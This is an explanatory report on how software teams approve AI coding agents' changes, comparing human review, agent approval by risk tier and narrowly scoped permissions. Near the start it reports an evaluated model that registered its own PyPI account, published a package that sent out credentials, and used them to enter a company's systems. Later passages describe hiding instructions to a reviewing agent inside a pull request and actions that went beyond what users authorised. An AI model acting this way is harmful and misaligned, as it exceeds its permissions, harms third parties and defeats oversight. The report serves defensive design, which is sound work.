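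The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs Python packages to scan them for malware. The package sent credentials from that system to the model, which used them to enter more of the company's systems. Removing the package prevented further installations but did not undo the exposure of those credentials.

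The model could publish because it had registered its own PyPI account. Nobody had given it access to an existing project, so trusted publishing on other people's packages would have made no difference. A staged release would probably not have helped either, because the model owned the account and would have been the one to approve the package. The malware scan that npm introduced that same week would suit this case better, because it runs before anyone can install the package and does not depend on the publisher's cooperation.

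Anthropic and Irregular were responsible for most of the missing gates. Blocking internet access would have prevented the upload, regardless of what the model concluded about its surroundings. If the exercise had needed a connection, a person could have approved each new account and upload. Anthropic says that it and Irregular should have checked every route to the internet beforehand and could have monitored the runs as they happened. Anthropic found the upload only in late July, during a review of 141,006 evaluation runs that it began after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

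## The case for a person approving every change

Anthropic's PyPI package and OpenAI's pull request both became public without anyone approving the specific upload. One remedy is to make a person approve each change before it takes effect. For the charity's website, someone with the authority to refuse a change would have to look at the diff and accept it before it entered main. Much of the case for this rule is about who answers for a change afterwards, so its supporters don't have to claim that people find more bugs than agents do.

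### Someone to answer for the change

If an agent changes a charity's sign-up form and sign-ups go to the wrong address for a week, the trustees will want to know who accepted the change and why. An agent can produce an explanation, but it can't pay damages or lose its job. *Quo Vadis, Code Review* (2025), a survey study, warns that teams may hand part of the judgement to tools that cannot bear responsibility, while developers remain formally accountable. Its respondents repeatedly wanted to keep human oversight, and some cited legal exposure.

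Responsibility is also harder to assign when many parties contribute to a decision. In an example from *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), an agent writes a confident but misleading security report, and a developer trusts it and approves the change. If the software then fails, it is hard to say who is at fault. The paper proposes that agents do much of the reviewing but only people can merge. This identifies someone who can explain the decision, but it doesn't fully settle who is at fault, since the developer in the example had also approved the change.

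Holding an agent's operator responsible for everything the agent does, instead of having a person approve each change, works badly when nobody knows who the operator is. Shambaugh wrote that the deployer of the agent that attacked him was responsible in theory, but that finding whose computer it ran on was impossible in practice. This alternative works better inside a company, where the operator is easy to find. Even there, a developer who starts forty tasks on Monday may know nothing about the thirty-first. Requiring approval at least gives someone an occasion to look at it.

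*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) examined the statements of four well-known users of coding agents, all of whom hold the human responsible for the outcome. Armin Ronacher treats every line as his own responsibility, and Mitchell Hashimoto insists on a thorough manual review before anyone ships AI-written code. But the study quotes a practitioner who no longer reads most of the code. A person can accept responsibility for a change without knowing what is in it, so a rule based on accountability still has to specify what the approver must read or test.

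### A second party with different blind spots

Separation of duties means that no single party can both make a change and authorise it. An attacker then has to compromise or deceive two parties to alter the charity's site, and a mistake has to get past both, whereas without separation one stolen token or one misunderstanding is enough. This matters more when one agent works on many projects. If the charity's agent maintains thirty repositories and misreads a new privacy rule, it could make the same error in all of them in an afternoon. Requiring separate approval for each repository would give people a chance to stop the error after the first one.

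The second party could be another agent, but it may share the first agent's blind spots. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without an external specification, a reviewing agent can only check the code against itself, not against what somebody wanted. If both agents come from the same model family, they also share training data and are likely to miss the same things. The paper calls such a pair "two samples from the same prior". A second approval would then add almost no protection.

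*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) found a weaker effect. The experiment planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all generated by one model. Two reviews by that model in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a different model raised the share to 56.7%. The same model therefore doesn't miss exactly the same errors each time, but adding a different model helped more than repeating the first. Part of the gain may come from the second model being a better reviewer, because the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by the strongest outside model.

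Song is the sole author, and the records of the same-model reviews don't include the raw output needed to check them. The experiment also had no human reviewers. It gives teams a reason not to rely on one model for both writing and reviewing, but the case for a human reviewer also depends on people noticing different errors than any available model does. A person may know, for instance, that the charity gave up an address last spring.

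### What SOC 2 and SLSA require

SOC 2 is an auditing framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). An independent accounting firm examines how a service company protects customer data. According to arc42's *SOC 2*, the result is a report that the company can share with customers, not a certificate.

Among other steps, criterion CC8.1 of AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) requires the company to authorise, design, document, test, approve and implement changes to software and other systems in a way that meets its objectives. The accompanying guidance separates authorisation before development from approval before implementation. At the charity, a manager might authorise the fix by assigning the issue to the agent, and someone would later approve the finished diff. The criterion doesn't require the approver to be separate from the author, or even to be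 human.

Other criteria cover separation of duties. Under CC6.3, companies should consider it, along with least privilege (giving each party only the access it needs), when they grant access. Under the guidance for CC5.1, management should separate incompatible duties but can use other controls where separation isn't practical. For example, a charity with one developer might ask a trustee to review the list of merges each month. CC8.1 doesn't require a person to approve every change, but a company can adopt that rule as its own control, and an auditor can then test whether the company followed it.

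SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that lets software users judge how much to trust the way a product was made. Version 1.2 includes a part on source code, whose fourth level is two-party review. SLSA (2025) described adding this level while that part was still a draft. At this level, SLSA's *Source* requires at least two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch before it goes in. Trusted persons are humans whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes.

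A change meets the requirement if one trusted person uploads it and a different trusted person reviews it, or if two trusted persons review it. If a developer submits the agent's fix under her own name, one colleague's approval is enough. If the agent submits it from its own account, the uploader isn't a person, so two people have to review it, which is stricter than requiring one person to approve every change. However, the developer who requested the fix could apparently be one of the two, whereas GitHub doesn't count a requester's approval of Copilot's work.

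The approval must cover the final revision, so any commits added during review need review too. It applies only to a particular place, such as one branch of one repository. If a team switches off the approval rule, it can claim the protection again only from a later revision onwards. An administrator's agent that removed the rule, merged a change and restored the rule would therefore interrupt the team's claim, provided the platform recorded the lapse.

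SLSA allows one exception that could leave its two-party review requirement with little effect. An organisation may permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, if it acts in explicitly defined contexts and no one person can influence its identity or codebase. A coding agent's program might meet the second condition even though anyone who writes an issue can influence what the agent does. The definition doesn't mention instructions or the model, so an organisation could argue either way about its own agent.

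### Copilot's default limits

GitHub's defaults for Copilot cloud agent put much of this view into practice. Nobody can merge the agent's draft pull requests until someone marks them as ready for review. The agent can't mark them as ready, approve them or merge them, so a person has to decide that the work is worth reviewing and later that it should be merged.

Other limits apply before that point. According to GitHub, only users with write access can set the agent to work, and comments from anyone else never reach it. The agent can make simple pushes but can't run Git commands directly. Before it finishes, automated tools check for security flaws, exposed passwords and risky components, and Copilot code review also checks the changes. The human reviewer gets the results along with the diff. Similarly, Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but don't approve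 any, according to *Who Approved This* (2026).

GitHub says the arrangement requires human review before a merge, but the agent's limits guarantee only that a human performs the merge. In a repository with no required approvals, the developer who asked for the fix could mark the pull request ready and merge it without opening the diff. A team that wants a second person involved also has to require an approval for merges into main.

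By default, GitHub treats the agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project and holds build workflows until a person approves them. A workflow runs the agent's code, sometimes with access to tokens and other secrets, so harmful code could do damage before anyone merges it.

In March 2026, GitHub let repository administrators turn off this hold. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, which uses the agent's earlier name, explains that waiting for approval makes it slower to validate Copilot's work and find out whether tests pass. The hold stayed on by default, and GitHub acknowledged that skipping approval carries risks.

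Supporters of human approval face a tradeoff in deciding whether to hold the tests until a person releases them. If they do, someone at the charity has to release the tests before seeing whether the form accepts a plus sign. If the tests run automatically, the reviewer has the results from the start, and the agent may already have fixed what failed. A person still has to merge the change, but the team loses the chance to inspect the code before it runs. That loss is small if the test workflows hold no secrets and large if they can deploy the site.

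### Open-source projects that require a responsible person

matplotlib's rule was the reason Shambaugh closed the agent's pull request in February 2026. Golin (2026) preserved the wording from that month in a proposal that NuttX, an operating system for small devices, adopt it too. Contributors who use AI must fully understand their changes and be able to explain why they are the correct approach. The rule also forbids posting AI-generated content through bots or agents. One NuttX contributor found this too strict, since people who write poor English might reasonably use AI to describe their work and would naturally go on to automate the submission. Golin accepted help with writing but not submission by a bot, because no human would be involved.

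Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* has since gone further. It makes the contributor responsible for the result and bars outside agents from opening issues or pull requests. It also lists as unacceptable any fix for a problem that the contributor couldn't have solved without AI, so a person can't submit such a fix even after reading and understanding it.

Other widely used projects have adopted comparable rules:

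| Project | What the responsible person must do | Limit on agents |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers | Read and review all generated material before asking others to, and answer questions about it | No action in the project's spaces without human approval |
| Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* | Review all generated code and sign off on the contribution | An assistant must not sign off or send anything itself |
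| NumPy's *AI Policy*, for a Python library for numerical work | Understand and explain both the new code and the related existing code | No autonomous pull requests |

The Linux kernel's rule has a legal basis. A "Signed-off-by" line certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code, and the kernel's developers hold that only a human can legally do so. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* reports that the document came out with Linux 7.0.

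LLVM's maintainers were still discussing their AI contribution policy in mid-January 2026, when Kleckner (2026) reported in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* that the project's council had given positive feedback. The maintainers later approved one exception, for a bot that uses language models to maintain certain build files, and will judge any others individually.

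These projects are fairly typical. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies, mostly from GitHub's most popular repositories. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions, while 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the change. An overlapping 43.4% explicitly hold the human contributor accountable, and no policy says that accountability is unnecessary. There are exceptions, such as one project that tells contributors they need not understand every line their agent wrote.

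Most of these rules concern the person who submits a change. The maintainers still decide whether to merge it, so in practice two people vouch for an accepted contribution. But a hosting platform can't tell whether the submitter understood the code. Maintainers have to find out by asking questions, which takes time that the rules are supposed to save.

### Too many changes to read

The main objection to requiring a person's approval for every change is that agents produce more than people can read. Suppose a team's agents open 40 pull requests a day and a careful review takes 15 minutes. That is ten hours of review a day, not counting revised versions. Agents' work may also need more rounds of discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also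 cites a study that found many AI-generated pull requests get no review. If the team keeps the rule without setting aside ten hours a day for review, its members will start approving changes they haven't read.

One reply is to limit the volume. Open-source maintainers already do this, since many of them review in their spare time. Kilo Code asks contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open, and PocketBase temporarily stopped accepting them from anyone but existing collaborators, according to Hora and colleagues. Under the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, maintainers may reject generated work outright or review it after human work. A company could likewise stop its agents from opening new pull requests while ten are waiting for review. It would lose some of the output it is paying for, and anyone who wants a person to approve every change has to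 accept that loss. LLVM accepts it openly by asking for contributions that are worth more to the project than the time spent reviewing them.

Teams can also ask for smaller changes. LLVM recommends reducing the size or complexity of a contribution that is too much work to review. Most respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, gave more weight to the size of an AI-authored change, and to the expertise of the person who prompted it, than to the usual signs of who wrote it. A reviewer can follow a one-line fix to the email field more easily than the same fix inside a rewrite of the form. But dividing 1,000 lines among ten pull requests still leaves 1,000 lines to read, and a reviewer who sees one part at a time may miss how the parts work together.

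The third reply is to require human approval only for entry to the main branch. Agents could merge one another's work without approval on a shared trial branch, and a person would approve the combined result. SLSA's two-person requirement allows this because it covers only protected branches. This approach saves effort when agents rewrite the same code several times, since the approver reads only the last version. If they work on forty unrelated things, the approver has to review all forty in the combined diff, because under SLSA, approvals given on the trial branch don't count towards main. The team also has to make sure nothing deploys from the trial branch, or the agents will publish work that nobody has approved.

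## The case for letting agents approve low-risk changes

Because agents produce so many changes, some companies no longer require a person to read them all. An agent approves the changes that could do little harm, and people review the rest. Supporters accept that agents make mistakes, but they argue that a team has limited hours for review, and that if a person must approve everything, people spend many of those hours on the changes where review helps least.

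### How reviewers spend their time

Vercel, a web hosting company, studied how people reviewed changes in its largest repository, which holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards. The repository receives over 400 pull requests a week, and a person used to have to approve every one. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, people approved more than half of them without commenting, and 18% in under five minutes. The average pull request still took 29 hours to go from ready for review to merged.

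A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to fix, and five minutes is plenty for a corrected spelling. But if most reviews are this light, the rule gives less protection than it seems to.

Suppose a team has two hours a day to review 40 pull requests. Divided equally, that is three minutes each. If agents approve 36 of them and people review the four that affect logins, payments or personal data, each of those four gets half an hour. Most projects can't solve the problem by adding reviewers. In research covered by Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026), 78.9% of the 25,264 agent pull requests were each handled by a single developer.

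### From pull request to automated approval

The first step is to assign each change to a risk tier, which groups changes by how much harm they could do and determines what approval they need. At Vercel, a language model reads the diff, title and description and labels the change HIGH or LOW. Changes to logins, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure are HIGH. Changes to styling, tests, documentation and features that are switched off are LOW. The model must quote lines from the diff before it gives a label, so that it relies on the code rather than on a reassuring title.

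Other companies sort changes differently. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a short program that assigns each change to a tier by counting changed lines and files and looking for security-related file names. The tier determines how many agents review the change. The messaging company Customer.io first rates a change's complexity, then raises the rating if the change touches a sensitive area, and only then considers tests and other safeguards. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, explains that tests make a complex change safer to approve but don't make it simpler.

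Because the sorting can go wrong, the next step is to exclude sensitive files from agent approval with fixed rules. At Vercel, a change to 100 or more files is always rated HIGH, and a change to files with designated code owners always needs human review, regardless of the model's rating. On GitHub, a team can enforce such exclusions by requiring approval from named teams. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of requiring two reviews from the security team for any change to authentication files. The charity could do the same for the file that sets where its sign-up form sends data.

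Reviewing agents then look for faults. Cloudflare runs up to seven, each with a narrow subject such as security, performance or documentation, and a coordinating agent removes duplicate and doubtful findings. Anthropic also uses narrow reviewers, and its deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, says in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that they don't share biases and blind spots. They probably do share some if they run on the same model, because in Song's experiment, bringing in a different model uncovered more errors than repeating the first. Cloudflare spreads the work across models from several companies.

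Vercel's approval, by contrast, follows directly from the LOW label. It is based on the kind of change the agent has seen, not on a search for bugs.

The system now approves the change or escalates it to a person. Cloudflare's rules lean towards approval. A single warning doesn't prevent it, but the system withdraws approval after several related warnings and blocks the merge if it finds a critical fault. A person can override the block in an emergency by commenting "break glass". At Customer.io, the agent escalated a change whose code had passed its tests. The developer needed three facts about each user but passed along a larger record that also contained names and email addresses, and an outside service would have stored all of it.

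Each decision goes into a log with its reasons. Vercel posts the label, an explanation and the quoted lines on the pull request, whereas 52% of its earlier human approvals had no documentation. If the agent keeps approving something it shouldn't, the team can look for the faulty rule.

At Vercel and Anthropic, new automated reviewers start without the authority to approve changes. Vercel's classifier labelled changes silently for about three weeks while the company adjusted it, then posted its labels for engineers to dispute before it began approving changes. Vercel decided in advance to stop if the share of reverted changes tripled from its usual 1.7%. At Anthropic, new reviewing agents post comments that need human approval, and security staff try to slip malicious changes past them.

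Finally, people at Anthropic check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards riskier code. The sample size needed depends on how rare the failures are.

### Results at Vercel and Customer.io

Vercel reports that its agent now approves 58% of pull requests in the repository without a human reviewer, and that the average merge time has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9. Vercel also reports that, during the trial, engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed.

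The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because engineers chose which changes to send for review and may have picked the ones they were less sure of. At the reviewed group's rate, the 671 unreviewed changes would have produced only two or three reverts, so zero could easily be luck. The result still suggests that skipping review didn't cause frequent, visible breakage. But changes are reverted only when somebody notices a problem, so a form that quietly sent data to the wrong place wouldn't be counted.

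The evidence that people reviewed risky changes better is mixed. Under the new process, each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to about five. The time to first review for large high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised security concerns rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. But the share of high-risk changes that people rubber-stamped fell only from 12.4% to 11.9%. The one rollback linked to an incident involved a change that the classifier had correctly labelled HIGH but a person then approved.

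Customer.io reports that AI approves over 60% of its pull requests, with more than 500 approvals in three months and no production incidents. The median merge time for AI-approved changes was 33 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours for all changes before AI approval. Some of that difference exists because the agent approves the simple changes, which people probably handled faster too. High-risk changes took about a day to merge.

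Vercel also argues that its process satisfies SOC 2 without manual review of every change, which fits the wording of CC8.1. The process wouldn't meet SLSA's two-party level, which doesn't count an agent's approval.

### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic introduced its reviewing agents as assistants to human reviewers. In March 2026, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* announced a product that would search pull requests for bugs but would not approve them, because "that's still a human call". Within the company, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%.

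By July, the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was letting agents do the whole review for some changes. In an interview published as *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu said that code owners still manually review every change to the core of the product, while automated review fully covers many changes to its "outer layers". The team took more than six months to reach this point. It removed human review from particular files once the agents were catching every issue people found in them, and it added the pull requests behind past incidents to the agents' tests.

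In August, Clinton described the practice across Anthropic. Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges. The company sorts its code by risk, and some entire codebases still require human approval. Clinton writes that engineers own final approval, but he also describes automated approvals of which people check only a sample. For those changes, people are responsible for the approval system rather than for each decision. He estimates that the current automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

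Anthropic began selling automated approval on 23 November 2026 as part of Claude Ship. A team writes a policy in ordinary language and stores it in the repository, and an agent called Claude Approvals applies it. If automatic merging is on, a change can enter the main branch without human involvement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026). Anthropic recommends that most customers first run the agent in observation-only mode.

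Spargo (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*, outlines Anthropic's own approval tiers. Changes to written instructions may need no human approvals, ordinary product changes may need one, and the riskiest changes may need two. A customer's policy can also state whether a change's author counts as one of the required humans. If the author counts, they can approve their own changes in the middle tier.

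Anthropic says that its Claude Code team merged more than twice as many pull requests in September as in June, while the share reverted fell by more than 40%. Nobody outside the company has checked these figures. If merges had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by 40%, the number of reverted pull requests would still have risen by a fifth. Automated review was also only one part of the team's process, so the figures don't measure its separate contribution.

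### Copilot approvals that count

By default, GitHub doesn't count Copilot's reviews towards required approvals, but *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (GitHub, September 2026) announced a preview that lets administrators change this. Every Copilot review now includes an opinion on whether the pull request is ready to approve, but this doesn't affect merging unless an administrator has turned approvals on. An enterprise can forbid Copilot approvals everywhere or leave the choice to its organisations, which can leave it to individual repositories. A repository administrator can limit the approvals to certain file paths, and GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval when someone pushes new commits.

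The charity could therefore let Copilot approve changes to its help pages while a person still approves changes to the form. But a file path is a rough guide to risk, because a help page can contain a link that sends donors to the wrong site.

Teams that turn approvals on also need to protect Copilot's instructions. A repository can contain files that tell Copilot how to review, and GitHub states that Copilot reads them from the branch under review. An agent could change where the form sends its data and, in the same pull request, add an instruction telling Copilot to ignore the destination. GitHub avoids this problem for code owners by reading the code owners file from the target branch. A team can reduce the risk by excluding the instruction files from the paths that Copilot may approve.

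Since August 2026, GitHub (2026) has offered automatic Copilot reviews of pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. If Copilot approvals are also turned on, one Copilot agent could approve a change that another wrote, unless GitHub adds a rule against it.

### Approving single commands

Agents can also need approval while they work, before they open a pull request. Claude Code originally asked the user before every file edit and command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. These prompts can stop an agent from deleting the wrong files, which a later review of the diff can't undo. But a long task can produce dozens of prompts, and people get used to clicking "approve". In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts.

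Auto mode sorts actions by risk, much as the systems for pull requests do. The agent can read files and edit the project without asking. A language model classifier checks most other actions, including commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't influence its decision. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check reviews anything the first flags. The default rules block pushes straight to main and production deployments. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

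Anthropic measured the full system on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Number | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from its employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | Allowed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise overwriting a branch's history. Anthropic said that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and that it was no substitute for careful review of critical infrastructure.

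Most people may not review approval requests carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. But the test environment less easily explains the decline during a session, and that decline supports the idea that frequent requests wear out people's attention.

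According to the same source, users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which is another reason to ask less often. Users may reject plans over matters of taste, but they are evidently reading them.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test in which auto mode did far worse, missing 81% of the actions it should have blocked across 128 deliberately ambiguous situations. Many risky changes got through as edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check. Anthropic exempts those edits because people can review them later through version control. If a team also lets an agent approve low-risk pull requests, some of those edits will no longer get that human review.

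### What a human review is worth

A human review is worth doing when the expected loss it prevents exceeds the cost of the review. That expected loss is the probability of a defect, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer would catch it and tests and agents would not, and by the loss the defect would cause.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 2% of changes contain a serious defect, that human review raises the chance of catching it by 20 percentage points, and that each review costs $50. If the defect would cost $500, a review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.20 × $500 = $2, so the team loses $48 by requiring it. If the defect would cost $100,000, the same review saves an average of $400. The review breaks even when the defect would cost $12,500.

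Review by an agent is also worth running only when it is expected to save more than it costs. When Anthropic launched Code Review, it put the average cost at $15 to $25 per review. Even if that review caught half of all defects, it would save an average of only $5 on a change with a 2% chance of causing a $500 loss. Vercel's classifier costs about five cents per assessment, so a team can run it on every change and keep expensive reviews, by agents or people, for the changes that justify them.

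The $50 also leaves out the cost of waiting. If a fix to a broken donation page waits 29 hours for approval, the charity loses donations during that time.

### The claim that agents will replace human inspection

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) goes further than the companies do and argues that agents can already serve every purpose of code review, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge within a team, at lower cost than people. In his view, having agents write code and people review it is a dead end, because the queue grows as agents write faster, and reviewers approve code on the grounds that it looks right and the tests pass. He would let approval by an independent agent be enough for most changes.

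In his paper, he argues from existing research and reports no new experiment. His most striking evidence is that agents resolve over 80% of the problems in a well-known benchmark, but that benchmark tests whether they can write a fix, not whether they can notice a fault in someone else's. The research he cites on automated review comments dates from 2022 and 2023. His claims about the limits of human review are better supported, since studies at Microsoft found that reviewers' comments mostly concern style and small improvements and seldom identify deep errors.

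Monperrus also expects human reviewers to add less and less value as agents catch more problems. In the invented example, if a person raised the detection rate by 5 percentage points instead of 20, the break-even loss would rise from $12,500 to $50,000. Human review of the $100,000 change would still be worth $100, twice its cost, and would cost more than it was worth only if the person added less than 2.5 points. As agents improve, human review would therefore stop being worth its cost for ordinary changes well before it did for dangerous ones.

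He accepts much of this. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable. In practice, his proposal is close to risk tiers, but with more changes in the lowest tier. He concedes that a reviewing agent may miss the same security problems as the agent that wrote the code, and suggests using models that specialise in security. He also concedes that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code, and he knows of no complete defence against this.

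### Severe harm in a change that looks safe

Risk tiers work only if a team can recognise a dangerous change before it does damage. Vercel's classifier failed to label about 8% of security changes and 7% of data-integrity changes as HIGH. The code-owner rule may have caught some of those, but only in files that someone had thought to protect.

A few such errors can outweigh the savings if the harm is severe enough. Suppose that some changes in the $500 tier could actually expose every customer's data, at a cost of $10 million. On the same invented figures, a human review of one such change is worth $40,000. Reviewing the entire tier would then pay for itself even if only about one change in 830 were of this kind. A sample the size of Vercel's would probably contain at most one, with only a 2% chance of being defective, so Vercel's clean record is almost no evidence about severe, rare harm.

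Attackers make this worse because they choose changes that will look harmless. They would aim to get a harmful change labelled LOW, yet Vercel says the worst result of a successful attack is one approved low-risk pull request. The company's precautions include removing invisible characters from what the model reads and never automatically approving first-time contributors' work. It acknowledges that researchers have broken published defences of this type.

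Supporters of risk tiers can answer that a person would often misjudge the same changes. The $40,000 figure depends on the reviewer adding 20 points of detection, which is unlikely if the change looks trivial and gets three minutes of review. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a production service. Anthropic's reviewing agent flagged the line, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it. A vendor will pick an example that makes its product look good, but this one does show that people can also struggle to spot a severe defect.

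A team can also sort changes by what the affected code can do, which is easier than predicting the harm from each diff. The charity could put its help pages in a separate repository with no access to the form or donors' data, and let agents approve changes only there. A mistake could still put a wrong phone number or a bad link on a page, but it couldn't expose the donor list.

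## The case for narrow permissions over more approvals

Keeping the help pages in a separate repository protects the donor list even if nobody notices a mistake. Advocates of narrow permissions would extend this arrangement to as much of an agent's work as possible. Each approval depends on the judgement of a person or another agent, but the platform blocks any action the agent's credential doesn't cover, regardless of what the agent has concluded.

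The advantage of narrow permissions over approvals grows with the number of changes agents propose. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of harmful changes, and the charity's agents propose 20 of them over a few years. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Even a reviewer who catches 99% would have an 18% chance of missing at least one. An action that the agent's credential doesn't allow will fail no matter how many times the agent tries it.

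Blocking internet access would have stopped Claude Mythos 5 from uploading to PyPI. But technical limits can fail too, as OpenAI's did when its model opened a public pull request.

In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) reviewed 142 studies of the security of software development with AI. They concluded that most proposed defences rely on a model judging correctly and address isolated threats, and they list enforceable limits on agents' authority among the unsolved problems.

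### Least privilege for one task

Teams usually apply least privilege (only the access needed) to a job, such as web developer, so the access has to cover everything the job might involve. With an agent, a team can apply it to a single task. The agent gets exactly the permissions the task requires and loses them when the task ends.

To fix the email field, the agent has to read one repository, push one branch and open one pull request. It doesn't need to see the charity's other repositories, approve or merge anything, edit workflows or publish a release.

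Permissions are usually much broader than this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of an agent that connects to GitHub with a classic token. The agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach, but it needs only two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues. The paper also cites research in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. That figure is better evidence of how common excess permissions are than of how dangerous they are, because a workflow with one harmless extra permission would be counted.

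### Narrowing an agent's access

Clinton recommends giving every agent a single-purpose identity with the minimum permissions for its job. The charity might have one agent that fixes faults and another that comments on pull requests. The commenting agent needs write access to "Pull requests" but only read access to "Contents", so it can't push or merge. If the two agents shared an account, it would need both sets of permissions, and anyone who took control of the commenting agent could change the code. With separate accounts, the charity can also switch off one agent without stopping the other.

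The agent's token can also have a time limit. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a GitHub App can obtain tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. If the agent accidentally prints such a token in a public log, someone who finds it the next day can't use it. An hour is still long enough for an automated attack, since 15 systems installed Claude Mythos 5's package in about that time. Restricting the token to one repository therefore probably matters more than the expiry. The agent also must not have access to the app's private key, because it could use the key to keep requesting new tokens.

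Narrow tokens can't stop the fixing agent from merging, because GitHub bundles the permission to merge with the permission the agent needs to push its branch. The charity's main branch still needs to require an approval that an agent can't supply.

The charity could arrange this by making two staff members the only code owners of the form, the workflows and the CODEOWNERS file, and requiring a code owner's approval to merge into main. If an administrator has turned on Copilot approvals, a Copilot review may count towards the general number of approvals, but it wouldn't satisfy the code-owner requirement because Copilot isn't a listed owner.

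This depends on who controls the owners' accounts. If the charity names a team as the owner, somebody has to keep agents' accounts out of that team. An owner who gives an agent a token that can submit reviews has in practice made the agent an owner. She could instead give it a fine-grained token without write access to "Pull requests". The agent can then push its branch, and she can open the pull request herself. That makes her the author, so the approval is left to the other owner.

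A code owner's approval still depends on judgement, but supporters of narrow permissions can accept this for a few files, especially those that determine what agents may do.

Limits don't restrain an agent that can change them, so the charity should withhold the "Administration" permission from every agent and never run one on an administrator's login. That protects the branch rules, but some limits are in files that anyone with write access can propose to change, such as workflows and the instructions that reviewing agents follow, so those files need human owners too.

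### How safe outputs work

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents inside GitHub Actions, often with nobody watching. It avoids the problem of bundled permissions by giving the agent no write access. The agent can only request a change, and a separate step checks the request and carries it out. GitHub calls these requests "safe outputs".

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the design assumes an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, rejects three common alternatives: forbidding agents to make any changes, which limits them to giving advice; manual approval gates, which create bottlenecks that defeat the purpose of automation; and broad permissions, which accept too much risk for convenience.

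Suppose the charity's agent fixes the email field through this system. The agent runs in an isolated container with a read-only token for GitHub. It can edit its working copy and make commits there but can't push them. The tokens for the AI model and other services stay in separate containers, so the agent can't read or leak them. When the fix is ready, the agent calls a tool to ask for a pull request. The tool writes the request to a file without contacting GitHub, and the system exports the agent's commits as a patch, a file that lists the changes.

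After the agent exits, ordinary programs check what it has requested. The team specifies which operations the agent may request and how many of each, so an agent with a limit of three pull requests can't open a fourth. The programs also remove secrets and unwanted links from the text. A team can add the AI model described in GitHub's *Threat Detection*, which looks for injected instructions, leaked secrets and malicious code, and blocks all the requests if it finds any. This check relies on a model's judgement, but the model can only block requests, so the other limits still apply if it misses something.

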